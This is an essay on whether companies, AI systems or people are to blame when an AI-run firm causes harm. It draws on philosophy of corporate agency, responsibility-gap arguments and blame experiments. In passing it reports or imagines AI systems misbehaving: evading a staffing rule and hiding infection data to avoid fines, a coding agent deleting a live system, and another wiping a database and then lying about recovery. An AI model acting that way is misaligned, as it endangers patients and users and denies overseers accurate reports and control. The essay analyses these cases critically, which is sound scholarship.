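Peter French argued in 1979 that companies can make their own decisions. Every company has what he called an internal decision structure, meaning an organisation chart and rules for making decisions. As Fourie explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), French thought that this structure combines the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the company's own. If an accountant at the human-run clinics suggests cutting a nurse's job, the suggestion becomes the company's decision only once the right committee approves it under the right rules. French concluded that we should treat companies as "full-fledged moral persons", a phrase that Youngstown State University's *Corporate Moral Agency* quotes.

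List and Pettit claim less. They think some organisations are group agents, with goals, beliefs and decisions that we cannot reduce to those of any one member. List's main reason is that economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without attributing goals and beliefs to them. If our best explanations need something, we have a provisional reason to think it is real. Such organisations can also collect information, choose between options and make moral judgements, for example through an ethics committee. But List denies that these organisations matter for their own sake.

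Manuel Velasquez has been the most persistent critic of this idea. By Fourie's account, he argues that a company's actions always originate in its members, who have intentions because they have conscious minds. On his view, a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, because we find it convenient to talk that way. We talk the same way when we say that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer. If Velasquez is right, there was nothing to blame at the ferry company beyond what its people thought and did.

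### A committee that decides what nobody wants

The best reply to Velasquez is a puzzle about voting. Suppose that three directors of the human-run clinics are deciding whether to withdraw a nurse from the evening session. Company policy is to withdraw the nurse if, and only if, the other nurses can cope, the session loses money, and the company has no other way to make the saving. The directors disagree about the facts:

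| | Can the others cope? | Does the session lose money? | Is this the only saving? | Withdraw the nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each question and then applies the policy, it withdraws the nurse, although all three directors think she should stay. If it votes only on the last question, it keeps the nurse, although each premise of the argument for withdrawing her has majority support. If the committee recorded all four votes, it would contradict itself.

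List's own version involves three judges and a breach of contract, and goes back to a 1986 article by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Any group that decides several connected questions democratically risks inconsistency if it follows the majority on every question. To act coherently, it must sometimes take a view that most of its members reject. This suggests that the group is itself an agent, because its view cannot then simply be what most of its members think.

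The puzzle refutes the simplest version of Velasquez's position, but it doesn't yet show that the company is to blame if a patient bleeds that evening. The directors presumably chose the voting procedure, and any of them could have objected when they saw the result. A spreadsheet that applied the policy to their votes would also produce a conclusion that none of them accepted, and nobody would blame the spreadsheet. The committee is a better candidate for blame only because it can judge its conclusion and change course.

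### From companies to AI systems

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List extends the argument to machines. He thinks an agent needs only some representation of how things are, some goals, and the ability to act on both. Human agents run on biological hardware, AI systems on electronic hardware, and group agents on social hardware (people and the rules that organise them). On this view, a company is already a kind of artificial intelligence. If a company can be to blame without being human, then not being human doesn't rule out blame for an AI system either.

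An AI system must still meet the conditions for blame. List accepted in 2021 that such a system might be hard to build, and did not claim that anyone had built one. It would need to be what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that we could challenge its decisions with moral reasons and it could respond to them. Language models now hold conversations of this kind, but it is harder to tell whether the reasons guide what they do. A conversable manager should change its mind for good reasons and resist bad ones. Luna, the gift-shop manager, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late only after a leading question. Human managers often fail at this too, and we blame them because we think they could have done better.

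List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks an AI system could have done better than it did, even though it runs on a computer that follows its program. He defines free will as the capacity to act on beliefs and goals, with alternatives to choose from and causal control over the result. He asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as having free will in this sense.

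List thinks that the alternatives relevant to free will are the ones at the level where we explain an agent's choices. An explanation of why an AI manager cut the nurses and spared the cleaners would mention its goals, its forecast and its budget. Those leave more than one rota open, even though the exact electrical state of the computer may determine what it does next. List argues the same about humans, whose brain cells may be just as deterministic as a computer's circuits.

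Control works similarly. The AI manager's goal of saving money controls the rota if the manager would not have cut the nurses without that goal, and would still have cut them if it had that goal but circumstances were slightly different. The precise pattern of current in the chips is a worse explanation, because many other patterns would have produced the same rota.

On List's account, we have no reason to attribute free will to thermostats and chess computers, because we can explain them perfectly well without mentioning choice. List treats a good explanation in terms of choice as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in. So if engineers found a simpler explanation of an AI system's behaviour, this could show that we had been wrong all along to attribute free will to it. Language models answer the same question differently when someone rephrases it, which raises the worry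 that they have no stable beliefs or goals at all. List regards this as largely an empirical matter.

List makes a parallel case for companies, so free will gives us no general reason to blame human-run firms and excuse AI-run ones. But free will isn't enough for blame. List thinks that great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, and we don't hold them responsible because they largely lack moral judgement. His argument therefore suggests that an AI manager may have free will, but not that it has the moral judgement needed for blame.

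A stricter view of control could rule out AI systems that meet List's conditions. According to de Haan (2023), in *Group Agents, Moral Competence, and Duty-bearers*, a morally competent agent must be able to update its own goals without any other agent having the power to interfere arbitrarily. An AI manager whose developer can retrain it at will seems to fail this test. De Haan thinks organised groups can pass it. When shareholders vote to change a company's aims, they act under the company's own rules, so the company is arguably updating itself. But if an outside developer can change an AI-run firm's goals by altering its model, the firm may fail the test too.

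### The missing members

Velasquez returned to the subject with a co-author, and their objection is aimed at the whole comparison between companies and machines. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A company consists of human agents and can act only through them.
2. The arguments about whether companies are responsible depend on this fact.
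3. An AI system does not consist of agents, and does not act through any.
4. Therefore, those arguments cannot tell us whether AI systems are responsible.

Bhargava and Velasquez leave open whether an AI system could ever be to blame. They suggest that it may be easier to defend AI responsibility directly than by arguing from the responsibility of companies, since they think the case for blaming companies is bad.

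Bhargava and Velasquez support the second premise with a dilemma. If some members of a company are to blame for what it did, then the company's intentions came from them and it had no way to refuse, so we should excuse it as we would a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist controls. If no member is to blame, we need to know how the company's own attitudes brought the harm about. To show why, they imagine a mafia boss who plans to murder a rival at a wedding. Before he can act, the toddler in his arms fires a gun, thinking it is a toy, and kills the rival. The boss wanted the rival dead, but he didn't murder him. They add that theories of company blame leave no room for excuses, such as the one an oil company would have if a foreign government planted a saboteur in it.

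The neuroscientist comparison would excuse everyone, since what a person does depends entirely on what their brain cells do. That dependence is no excuse, because the cells are parts of the person and not outsiders who have seized control. List makes a similar point about a person's muscles and visual cortex. The mafia example is better, but it doesn't seem to apply to the clinics. There the company's aim of saving $6 million led to a budget, then a rota, then the injuries, in the way aims normally produce results. The demand for excuses is fair, and a defender of company blame could meet it by asking whether the company had taken reasonable care to keep saboteurs out.

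The third premise is more important for AI-run firms. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a racist programmer who writes software for approving mortgages and later repents, while the software keeps discriminating. They think a company would change if all its members gave up their racism, because the members would start removing its racist policies. The clinics differ in the same way. If every manager of the human-run company had a change of heart tonight, the patients would probably have more nurses within weeks. The AI-run company has no manager who could have a change of heart, unless the system itself can.

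However, Bhargava and Velasquez were writing about AI agents such as self-driving cars. An AI-run firm has shareholders as well as an AI system, and it may have human directors and staff, as Luna's shop does. The third premise is therefore true of the software but false of most firms that use it. It fits an M-corp best, if the company has no human staff or directors.

List, by contrast, thinks that having no human members makes it less likely that blaming an AI system is just an indirect way of blaming people. He agrees that people make up a company, whereas they typically only design an AI system and switch it on. He compares the designers and the system to parents and their adult children, whom we regard as separate agents.

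### Replacing the directors

If the company replaced the three directors one at a time with AI systems that voted exactly as they would have, the table, the policy and the decision to withdraw the nurse would all stay the same. If the company was to blame before because of its structure, it would still be to blame after the third replacement, when only software is making the decision. Philosophers have begun to discuss the intermediate stages. At the University of Oxford's conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* in July 2025, David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on whether a mixed group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy.

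Someone who agrees with Velasquez that actions originate in people will instead say that the company's blame was only ever the directors' blame. On this view, each replacement removes some of that blame, and the final company has none that comes from its managers. Any blame that remains must belong to people elsewhere, such as the owner.

The fact that the directors were replaced gradually doesn't settle whether the company can still be to blame, because small changes can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Besides voting, the directors could look at the result and say that it was unacceptable. If the new systems can only vote, the company has lost this ability and no longer meets the conditions for blame. But if they can also recognise that the cut would be wrong, and act on that, it is hard to see why the company should be less to blame than before.

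In the original example, we know that the AI system chose the cheaper rota, but not whether it could have judged that rota to be wrong. The human-run company certainly could have, because its managers could, and it ignored moral reasons it was able to consider. So we can blame it with more confidence. Blaming the AI-run company is equally justified only if its system has the same ability, which depends on how the system was built, not just on its being an AI.

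List would allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility themselves or their legal representatives take it on. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability: A Comment on List* replies that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulty and the other ways of checking an AI system's quality. That may be right as policy, since a clinic run by an AI system could be safe even if nobody could sensibly blame the system.

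### Guilt

We usually want people who have done wrong to feel guilty, and a machine may be unable to. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that blame is supposed to hurt the one blamed. They suggest that punishing a self-driving car for killing someone, for example by infecting it with a virus, would be about as productive as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado.

But companies don't seem to feel guilt either. List thinks they have no conscious experience, because consciousness probably requires dense internal feedback like that in the human cortex, which organisations lack. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) questions whether robots or companies have an inner life. Both may fail to be moral agents if moral agency requires one, but they might qualify under a weaker standard. Anyone who excuses the AI-run company because it cannot feel guilty should therefore also excuse the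 human-run company and the ferry company, though they could still blame the managers.

Perhaps a company can have something that functions like guilt. It can admit what it did, compensate the victims, change its procedures, and treat its past conduct as a reason to do so. A University of Vienna project on blaming groups lists a paper in which de Haan criticises both sides of the debate for assuming that groups must satisfy exactly the same conditions as individuals. If he is right, we shouldn't dismiss company guilt merely because it involves no feeling. An AI-run company could then have the same kind of guilt, provided its system responded to the wrong it had done and not just to the bad publicity.

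If the patients complain to the human-run company, their letter may reach a manager who feels guilty about the harm, whereas at the AI-run company it may reach only the AI system. Many patients would reasonably care about this difference. But the manager's guilt doesn't mean that the company itself feels guilty.

### Companies that would rather not know

If only agents with moral judgement can be to blame, a company has a reason to get rid of its moral judgement. The essay *Dealing with corporations' ability to undermine their own moral capacity*, written for graduate applications, calls companies "self-adjusting agents" because they can weaken their moral capacities and restore them later. Nothing forces them to mature as biology and upbringing force most children to. The essay's example is Instagram, whose internal research found that it was harming teenagers' mental health. If we punish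 companies more harshly for harms they knew about, a selfish company would stop doing such research.

The essay proposes that the law should require every company to have enough moral capacity to understand that it has a duty to develop more, and should penalise harmful acts whether or not the company understood them. If one company does wrong, and a second does the same wrong after dismantling its ethics committee and stopping data collection, both receive the same penalty for the act. The second also receives a penalty for neglecting its duty, which reverses the usual incentive to stay ignorant. The essay acknowledges that companies might build only an imitation of moral capacity, and that penalties without fault could harm the economy.

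Human-run firms can also be tempted to stay ignorant, but AI-run firms may find it easier to give in. A human-run company has to sideline people who may object, resign or talk to a journalist, while an AI-run company might only have to change an instruction. A system that runs dialysis clinics and aims to minimise costs, including fines, might stop counting infections without its owner asking it to, if the records led to larger fines.

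Pettit worried that if companies escaped blame, people would set them up to do harm with impunity. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that anyone who does so is to blame for setting up the company. This is a good answer to the case of an owner who arranges such ignorance on purpose, but it doesn't cover the system that stops counting infections on its own, without anyone intending it to.

De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, argues that a company cannot escape responsibility permanently in this way. It may not have been a moral agent when it did the harm, but if others restore its moral capacities, it can then be responsible for what it did earlier. In an AI-run firm, restoring them might mean installing a new model, and then the system that cut the nurses would no longer be there to answer the patients. This is a serious problem for anyone who blames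 the system, but anyone who blames the company can accept it, just as they can accept a new board apologising for what the old one did.

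## Whether any person is to blame

Even if neither the AI system nor the company is to blame for the 40 injuries, some person might be. At the human-run clinics, the managers are obvious candidates, because they knew about the risk and took it. At the AI-run clinics, the candidates are the people who built the system, those who installed it and those who own the company, but none of them drew up the rota. A well-known argument concludes that nobody is to blame in cases like this.

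### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagines a lift that learns from the movements of people in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had been adjusting its own settings ever since it went into service, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. The reasoning applies to any system that learns:

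1. A person is to blame for what a machine does only if they had control over it and could have known what it would do.
2. The makers and owners of a learning system cannot control or predict some of what it does.
3. So they are not to blame for those things.
4. The system cannot be to blame either.
5. Therefore, nobody is to blame.

Matthias was mainly interested in the first three steps. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, defended the whole argument, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. If the programmers took care and warned the army about the aircraft's limitations, Sparrow thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Blaming the commanding officer seems more reasonable, since officers who order an artillery barrage are responsible for the shells that miss. But Sparrow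 thinks this becomes unfair once a weapon chooses its own targets, which artillery doesn't do. He argues that the aircraft can't be blamed either, because we can blame only what we can punish, and punish only what can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because we owe it even to our enemies that somebody is responsible for their deaths.

If a man hires a killer, the killer acts autonomously, and both of them are fully to blame. This conflicts with Sparrow's assumption that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. So an AI manager's independence doesn't excuse its owner. Unlike the killer's client, the owner of the clinics never asked for anybody to get hurt, and his defence has to be that he couldn't have foreseen the harm.

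Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to take the blame for what they do. The comparison is good, but it may not support his conclusion, because we blame the commanders severely. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. He was guilty of this crime regardless of what each child did in the war.

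### What an owner has to foresee

The second step of the argument is true if predicting a system's behaviour means predicting each thing it does. Nobody could have predicted which nurse would be missing on which evening. Matthias considers whether statistical knowledge would be enough, such as knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, and dismisses it because it doesn't guarantee that any particular lift will work. He seems to dismiss it too quickly. We blame a driver who goes through a red light even though he can't predict whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone.

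Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, suggests a better standard for executives of large organisations. It requires only that they should have known that the kind of mistake was probable, not that they foresaw a particular subordinate's specific act.

The mistake at the clinics was easy to foresee in this sense, because nurses are expensive, the system's goal was profit, and the likely fines were smaller than the savings. In trials, an AI manager had also offered an illegally low wage, and in simulations AI managers had formed cartels. An owner who read about these trials and then told an AI system to maximise profit, without setting any limits, could hardly claim to be surprised when it broke the law. The excuse of ignorance is strongest for the first accident of its kind and weakens with each one that people hear about.

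The argument also requires control, and Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, thinks that commanders have more of it than Matthias and Sparrow allow. On his definition, someone controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that:

- if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

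A commander who sends out an autonomous drone doesn't control whether it bombs one particular column of soldiers, since it might not have done so in a slightly different situation. But the commander does control whether there is a risk of such a bombing, because keeping the drone on the ground would avoid it. Himmelreich thinks this control is enough to make the commander at least partly responsible.

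Himmelreich restricts this claim to cases in which the commander could have avoided the risk by not using the weapon. But a clinic owner who doesn't install an AI manager has to appoint a human one, and in the matched pair the human managers injured just as many patients. So it isn't clear that the decision to use AI, taken alone, created the risk of understaffing. However, the owner also decided whether to impose a minimum number of nurses that the system could not change. Every similar situation without that minimum carries a serious risk of understaffing, which the minimum almost eliminates. He therefore controlled the risk through the limits he set or failed to set, and we can blame him for that.

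This reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose the owner did impose a minimum, read the staffing figures every month and paid outsiders to test the system. Suppose the system still got round the rule by registering porters as nurses, which nobody had ever seen an AI manager do. The owner took a risk, but a reasonable one. Himmelreich allows that a responsible person need not be blameworthy and may only owe an explanation, and perhaps an apology. The careful owner owes the patients that much, but there may be nobody for them to blame.

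Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* argues that technology doesn't create responsibility gaps, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new kinds of technology. We can extend some of this practice to an AI manager by asking for its reasons, telling it that they were bad, and making it do better. But whether it deserves blame depends on whether it can make moral judgements, and extending the practice to it doesn't give it that ability.

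### Many hands

Even when humans run an organization, it can be hard to find anyone to blame for the harm it does. Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Thompson thought that blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together both distort what responsibility is. He preferred to ask what each person caused, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

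The *Deepwater Horizon* disaster shows how hard it can be to establish whether any person is to blame. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill. BP, the oil company in charge of the well, pleaded guilty to 11 felony charges over the deaths and agreed to pay $4 billion in criminal penalties. In its plea, BP admitted that its two most senior supervisors on the rig had negligently caused the deaths by failing to act on clear signs that the well was not secure.

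Prosecutors charged both supervisors with manslaughter. A judge dismissed half of the charges because the law on negligent deaths at sea applied to people who run ships, not people who drill wells. The other half required proof of gross negligence, and prosecutors dropped them in 2015, saying they could no longer meet the legal standard. One supervisor admitted a minor pollution offence and received probation, a jury acquitted the other of the same offence, and nobody went to prison for the disaster.

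Prosecutors could show that the supervisors had misjudged a crucial pressure test, which BP accepted was negligent, but not that either man had been careless enough to be guilty of manslaughter. They never charged any executive on shore over the deaths. A presidential commission found that many of the decisions that raised the risk had also saved time and money, but people at three different companies had made those decisions, and none of them had intended to blow up the rig.

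In later work, Thompson uses the same spill to show that we often give up on individual blame too early. If the popular excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" works for one employee, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible for anything a company does. Thompson also recommends describing the harm more narrowly, because even if no individual caused the pollution of the Gulf, some individuals did skip the usual safety precautions. He accepts, though, that after we have given every individual the blame they deserve, the total can still seem far too small for the damage.

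Pettit goes further, claiming that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call this the "problem of no hands" and think Pettit is too quick to conclude that it arises. Any of the three clinic directors whose votes removed a nurse they all wanted to keep could have objected, so it isn't obvious that none of them was responsible.

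### The wish to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, thinks the hardest problem after a machine hurts somebody is people's desire for retribution. People who suffer harm look for a culprit and want the culprit to suffer in proportion to their guilt. Robots will cause more and more harm, but they won't deserve punishment, and usually their makers won't either. Large teams build most robots, so any blame that falls on the makers will be divided among many people. Danaher calls the resulting mismatch a "retribution gap". Compensation is a separate and easier problem, because courts can order someone to pay without proof that anyone was at fault.

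If we should punish only people who deserve it, it is hard to see what is wrong with punishing nobody when nobody deserves it. Danaher accepts this point but worries that people will find a scapegoat.

Human-run firms can leave the same wish unsatisfied. Danaher mentions that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers to suffer and was not content with fines for banks. But people who were angry with the banks believed that guilty bankers were getting away with it, whereas Danaher claims that when robots cause harm, there are often no guilty people to find. These situations can look identical from the outside, and the owner of an AI-run firm would naturally prefer us to believe that nobody is guilty.

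Someone could volunteer to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough rank could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. A clinic owner could do the same, which would give the patients somebody to question and might lead him to supervise the system more carefully. But accepting blame doesn't make a person deserve it. A mother who offers to go to prison in place of her son may be admirable, but she hasn't committed his crime.

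In practice, the person who takes the blame may not be senior and may not have volunteered. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe an incident at Amazon in December 2025, when an engineer asked an AI coding tool called Kiro to fix a fault. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the whole live system, and customers in mainland China lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error" because the engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no way to interrupt Kiro. They call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", the researcher M. C. Elish's term for a person who absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

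If they are right about the engineer, someone else may still be to blame. Amazon required two people to approve certain changes, but it had written that rule for human engineers and never extended it to AI agents. Whoever was responsible for the rule seems a much better candidate for blame. Blaming a scapegoat can make it look as though we have dealt with a gap in responsibility, when we have stopped looking before finding the person responsible.

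### Whether a gap would be bad

The philosopher Peter Königs asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to show that AI creates them and that it would be bad if it did. The second is harder to show than it looks. If surgeons at a hospital killed five patients a year through carelessness, and a new technique reduced this to one death a year from a complication nobody could foresee, it would be very strange to complain that there was no longer anyone to blame.

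Himmelreich's definition of a gap raises the same doubt. A gap exists when something that can act but cannot bear responsibility does a thing for which no one is responsible, and a human who did the same thing would be responsible for it. He admits that this also covers animals. If a wild bear kills a hiker, there is a gap, but few people think the death is worse because no one is responsible for it.

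*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, a later paper by Danaher, welcomes some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails somebody, and it can be a relief to hand them to a machine. In the early 1960s, for example, Seattle had far more dialysis patients than machines, and a committee of seven local people had to choose who would be treated and who would die. Someone might understandably want to spare people that job. But the understaffed clinics faced no such dilemma, because they could have paid $6 million for the nurses they needed.

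Responsibility gaps can still have bad effects. Managers who expect blame have a reason to be careful, and some owners might install an AI system to avoid blame, much as Pettit feared that people would set up companies to do harm with impunity. But those would be false gaps, where someone is to blame and has arranged to look blameless. In a genuine gap, everyone involved has already done what they reasonably could.

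### Who could have foreseen the missing nurses

At a clinic where software only advises, the manager who signs the rota is usually to blame, provided she had a real chance to refuse. Medsker and Virmani think she needs to know why the system recommends the rota and what data it used, and to have enough time to consider it and a power of refusal that the system can't bypass. A manager who receives 200 rotas at nine in the morning, with a button marked "approve", has very little of this. In that case, whoever designed the approval process and called it human oversight is to blame instead.

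Suppose instead that an AI system manages the clinics while human directors supervise it. The directors can't predict each rota, but they know that a manager with a savings target may cut nurses, because human managers do. A monthly count of nurses and patients would have shown them that there were too few nurses. If they never asked for one, they are to blame in the same way as directors who fail to supervise a human manager. In the human-run company the manager is also to blame, but that doesn't make its directors any less guilty.

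The directors might say that the system had far more information than they did. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats this as a version of an old problem about delegating work, and warns that the usual methods of monitoring may fail when an AI agent works very fast and on a very large scale. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months, without saying which methods it may use. But people who know they can't follow what an agent is doing have more reason to limit it beforehand, and they can set a limit such as a minimum of four nurses per shift without understanding how a neural network works.

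The system's developer could foresee the danger only in general terms, since it may not have known that anyone would use the model to run a dialysis clinic. If the developer's tests showed that the model broke staffing laws to save money, and it told its customers, then a customer who used the model anyway bears most of the blame. If the developer hid the results, it bears much of the blame, and the clinic's owner may have an excuse.

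### The owner who didn't look

A passive owner will say he had no idea that nurses were missing. This defence sounds natural, and the person responsible for an AI agent recently offered a similar one. The agent had published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, after he rejected some of its code. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) reports that the person later contacted Shambaugh anonymously to explain that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. That explains what happened, but it is a poor excuse, because overseeing the agent was that person's job.

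Thompson says that ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The passive owner's ignorance is deliberate, negligent or both, so he is to blame for something. It is harder to say whether he is less to blame than the manager of the human-run clinics, who saw the figures and cut the nurses anyway.

One reason to think the owner is less to blame than the manager is that he might have behaved better if he had seen the manager's figures. If he would still have kept the savings, his ignorance made no difference to the patients, and his attitude to them is as bad as the manager's. If he would have brought back the nurses at once, he seems careless rather than callous, and less to blame.

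But this test gives the wrong answer for a third kind of owner. He suspects that the clinics are short of nurses, and he avoids finding out because he knows his conscience would make him pay for more. He would have done the right thing if he had seen the figures. Such people need not be rare or monstrous, since most of us have left a letter unopened for a similar reason. But forty patients depended on what this owner avoided learning, and it is hard to see why he should get any credit for a conscience that he worked to keep uninformed. He seems about as much to blame as the manager.

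The owner of an AI-run firm can stay ignorant of what it does by not logging in. In an Undark article, the physician Adam Schiavi proposes that every AI agent should have a publicly named "human-of-record", who sets the limits of what it may do and remains answerable if it exceeds them. This would make it much harder for a careless owner to claim that monitoring the firm was someone else's job, though it wouldn't make a careful owner guilty of an unforeseeable accident.

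### A difference in kind or in size

In most AI-run firms, then, the gap looks much like the one in human-run firms. Somebody had power over the number of nurses and could have asked about it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) discusses machines and collective agents together, and argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective because it conflates problems of knowledge with problems of control. Both problems arise at both clinics. We may not be able to find out who knew about the missing nurses, and the people who should have controlled the rota may not have.

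The gap could even be smaller at the AI-run clinics, if they keep logs like Luna's. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the American defence institute DKI APCSS, adds that such records can include the options a system rejected, whereas human decisions under stress have always been opaque. A log would have helped the investigators of *Deepwater Horizon*, who had to work out how two men had interpreted a pressure test on a rig that had since sunk. The log has to be made at the time, however, because the system's own later account may be false. Medsker and Virmani describe an AI agent on the coding platform Replit that wiped a company database in 2025 and then falsely told the user that he couldn't restore the data. A log of the system's reasoning also wouldn't prove what its owner knew, unless it showed which reports he had opened.

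Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands would work at either kind of firm. He proposes giving named people the job of watching for flaws in how an organisation works, with enough independence and knowledge to do it properly. If such a flaw later causes a disaster, we will know whom to blame. An AI-run company with human directors or an owner could already appoint such a person.

The founder of a company with no human in control may be to blame for launching it without limits or an off switch. But suppose the company injures the patients 40 years later, when the founder is dead and it has replaced its own software many times. A human-run firm of the same age would have had new managers every few years, each of whom could have asked about the nurses and would have been to blame for not asking. At the AI-run company, no person has been in a position to ask since the founder left. Better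 records would not remove this difference in kind. Appointing one person who could see and change the rota would remove most of it, but then the company would have a human in control.

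## What experiments show about blame for people, companies and machines

The arguments so far depend on judgements about imagined cases, such as whether a patient could resent an AI system. Psychologists have put similar cases to thousands of people, keeping the harm the same and changing who or what caused it. People often react differently, but most of the differences are modest and they don't all go in the same direction.

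### The same discrimination by a person or an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told people about a technology company that hired almost no women because women's applications got lower ratings at the first stage. In one version a human resources specialist gave the ratings, and in the other a self-learning algorithm did.

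In the main test, 770 Americans rated their outrage at the discrimination from 0 to 100. The average was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. The gap was 0.42 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The difference was not statistically significant among the first 240 participants, so the researchers recruited more. They found the same pattern for discrimination by race and by age, and a smaller effect of 0.26 in a British sample of about 1,500.

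Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist, and this statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. A later experiment varied who had written the algorithm. When its makers were known for treating women badly, outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as for a human (5.85). When women ran the company that made it and paid everyone equally, outrage fell to 4.96. People therefore don't seem to excuse a decision just because an algorithm made it, and their outrage may depend on whether they see somebody's contempt behind it. But as Bigman and colleagues admit, participants may simply have disliked the sexist company, and this may have affected their other answers.

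Bigman also worked on experiments that found the opposite. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. This was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than eight full studies, but its findings make it risky to assume that people always think machines are free of prejudice.

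For AI-run firms, anger at the company matters more than anger at the algorithm. Bigman and colleagues measured anger at a company before and after 458 people learned of discrimination in its hiring. Beforehand, outrage averaged 24 if the company used an algorithm to screen applicants and 11 if it used a person. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) suggests this is because people resent it when a machine with no understanding of fairness makes important decisions about them. After people learned of the discrimination, the averages were 65 and 60, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Using an algorithm didn't protect the company, although outrage rose by less. In another experiment, which asked about blame, punishment and anger together, the reaction to the company was slightly milder when it used an algorithm (54 against 60). The company also got less credit when an algorithm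 favoured women than when a person did.

Judgments of the company differed most when 225 men considered a lawsuit. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its liability at 49 if an algorithm had discriminated and 67 if a person had, an effect size of 0.61. But the lawsuit was for intentional discrimination, and the participants had just read that this requires proof of prejudice. Anyone who thought the algorithm had no prejudice was arguably applying the rule correctly. The result therefore doesn't show that the same men would excuse a company for leaving dialysis patients without nurses.

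### An employee, a company and a robot

An experiment about pollution is closer to the clinics, because the harm is physical and the robot is a manager. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) asked 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season makes many local people ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

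Participants thought the conduct was about equally wrong whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. They also blamed the company about as much as the employee, but they blamed the robot less than either when people fell ill. Setting the other factors aside, what Jarvis knew explained about 22% of the variation in blame, while the type of agent explained about 4%. Each of the 12 versions of the story had about 43 readers, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

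Strangely, the robot that knew about the pollution got less blame when people fell ill than when rain kept them from falling ill. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people look for a human who is really responsible when a machine causes serious harm, but feel no need to when nobody is hurt. This is plausible, but participants weren't asked whom else they blamed.

Other researchers have found that people are harsher on machines. Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people about an agent who must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Participants blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to make the sacrifice, according to Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to people and machines in dozens of scenarios for their book *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), and concluded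 that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, we would expect people to blame an AI manager more than a human one when things go badly, the reverse of what happened to the robot on the farm.

It is hard to say which of these findings applies to the clinics. The human managers there had bad intentions, or at least indifferent ones, and the results were bad at both companies. People may also see an AI-run firm more as a company than as a machine. Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier found in 2015 that people see companies as able to think but not to feel, and so get angry with companies that do harm but have little sympathy for companies that suffer it. People might then be as angry with an AI-run firm as they usually are with companies, and show it none of the leniency they showed the robot.

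### Where the blame goes

Carro and Lagnado ran experiments on how people divide blame between an AI system and the person who gave it a task. In each story, somebody loses money because an AI system hacks into bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants' blame averaged 87 out of 100 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen to hack, blame averaged 50 for the user and 74 for the AI.

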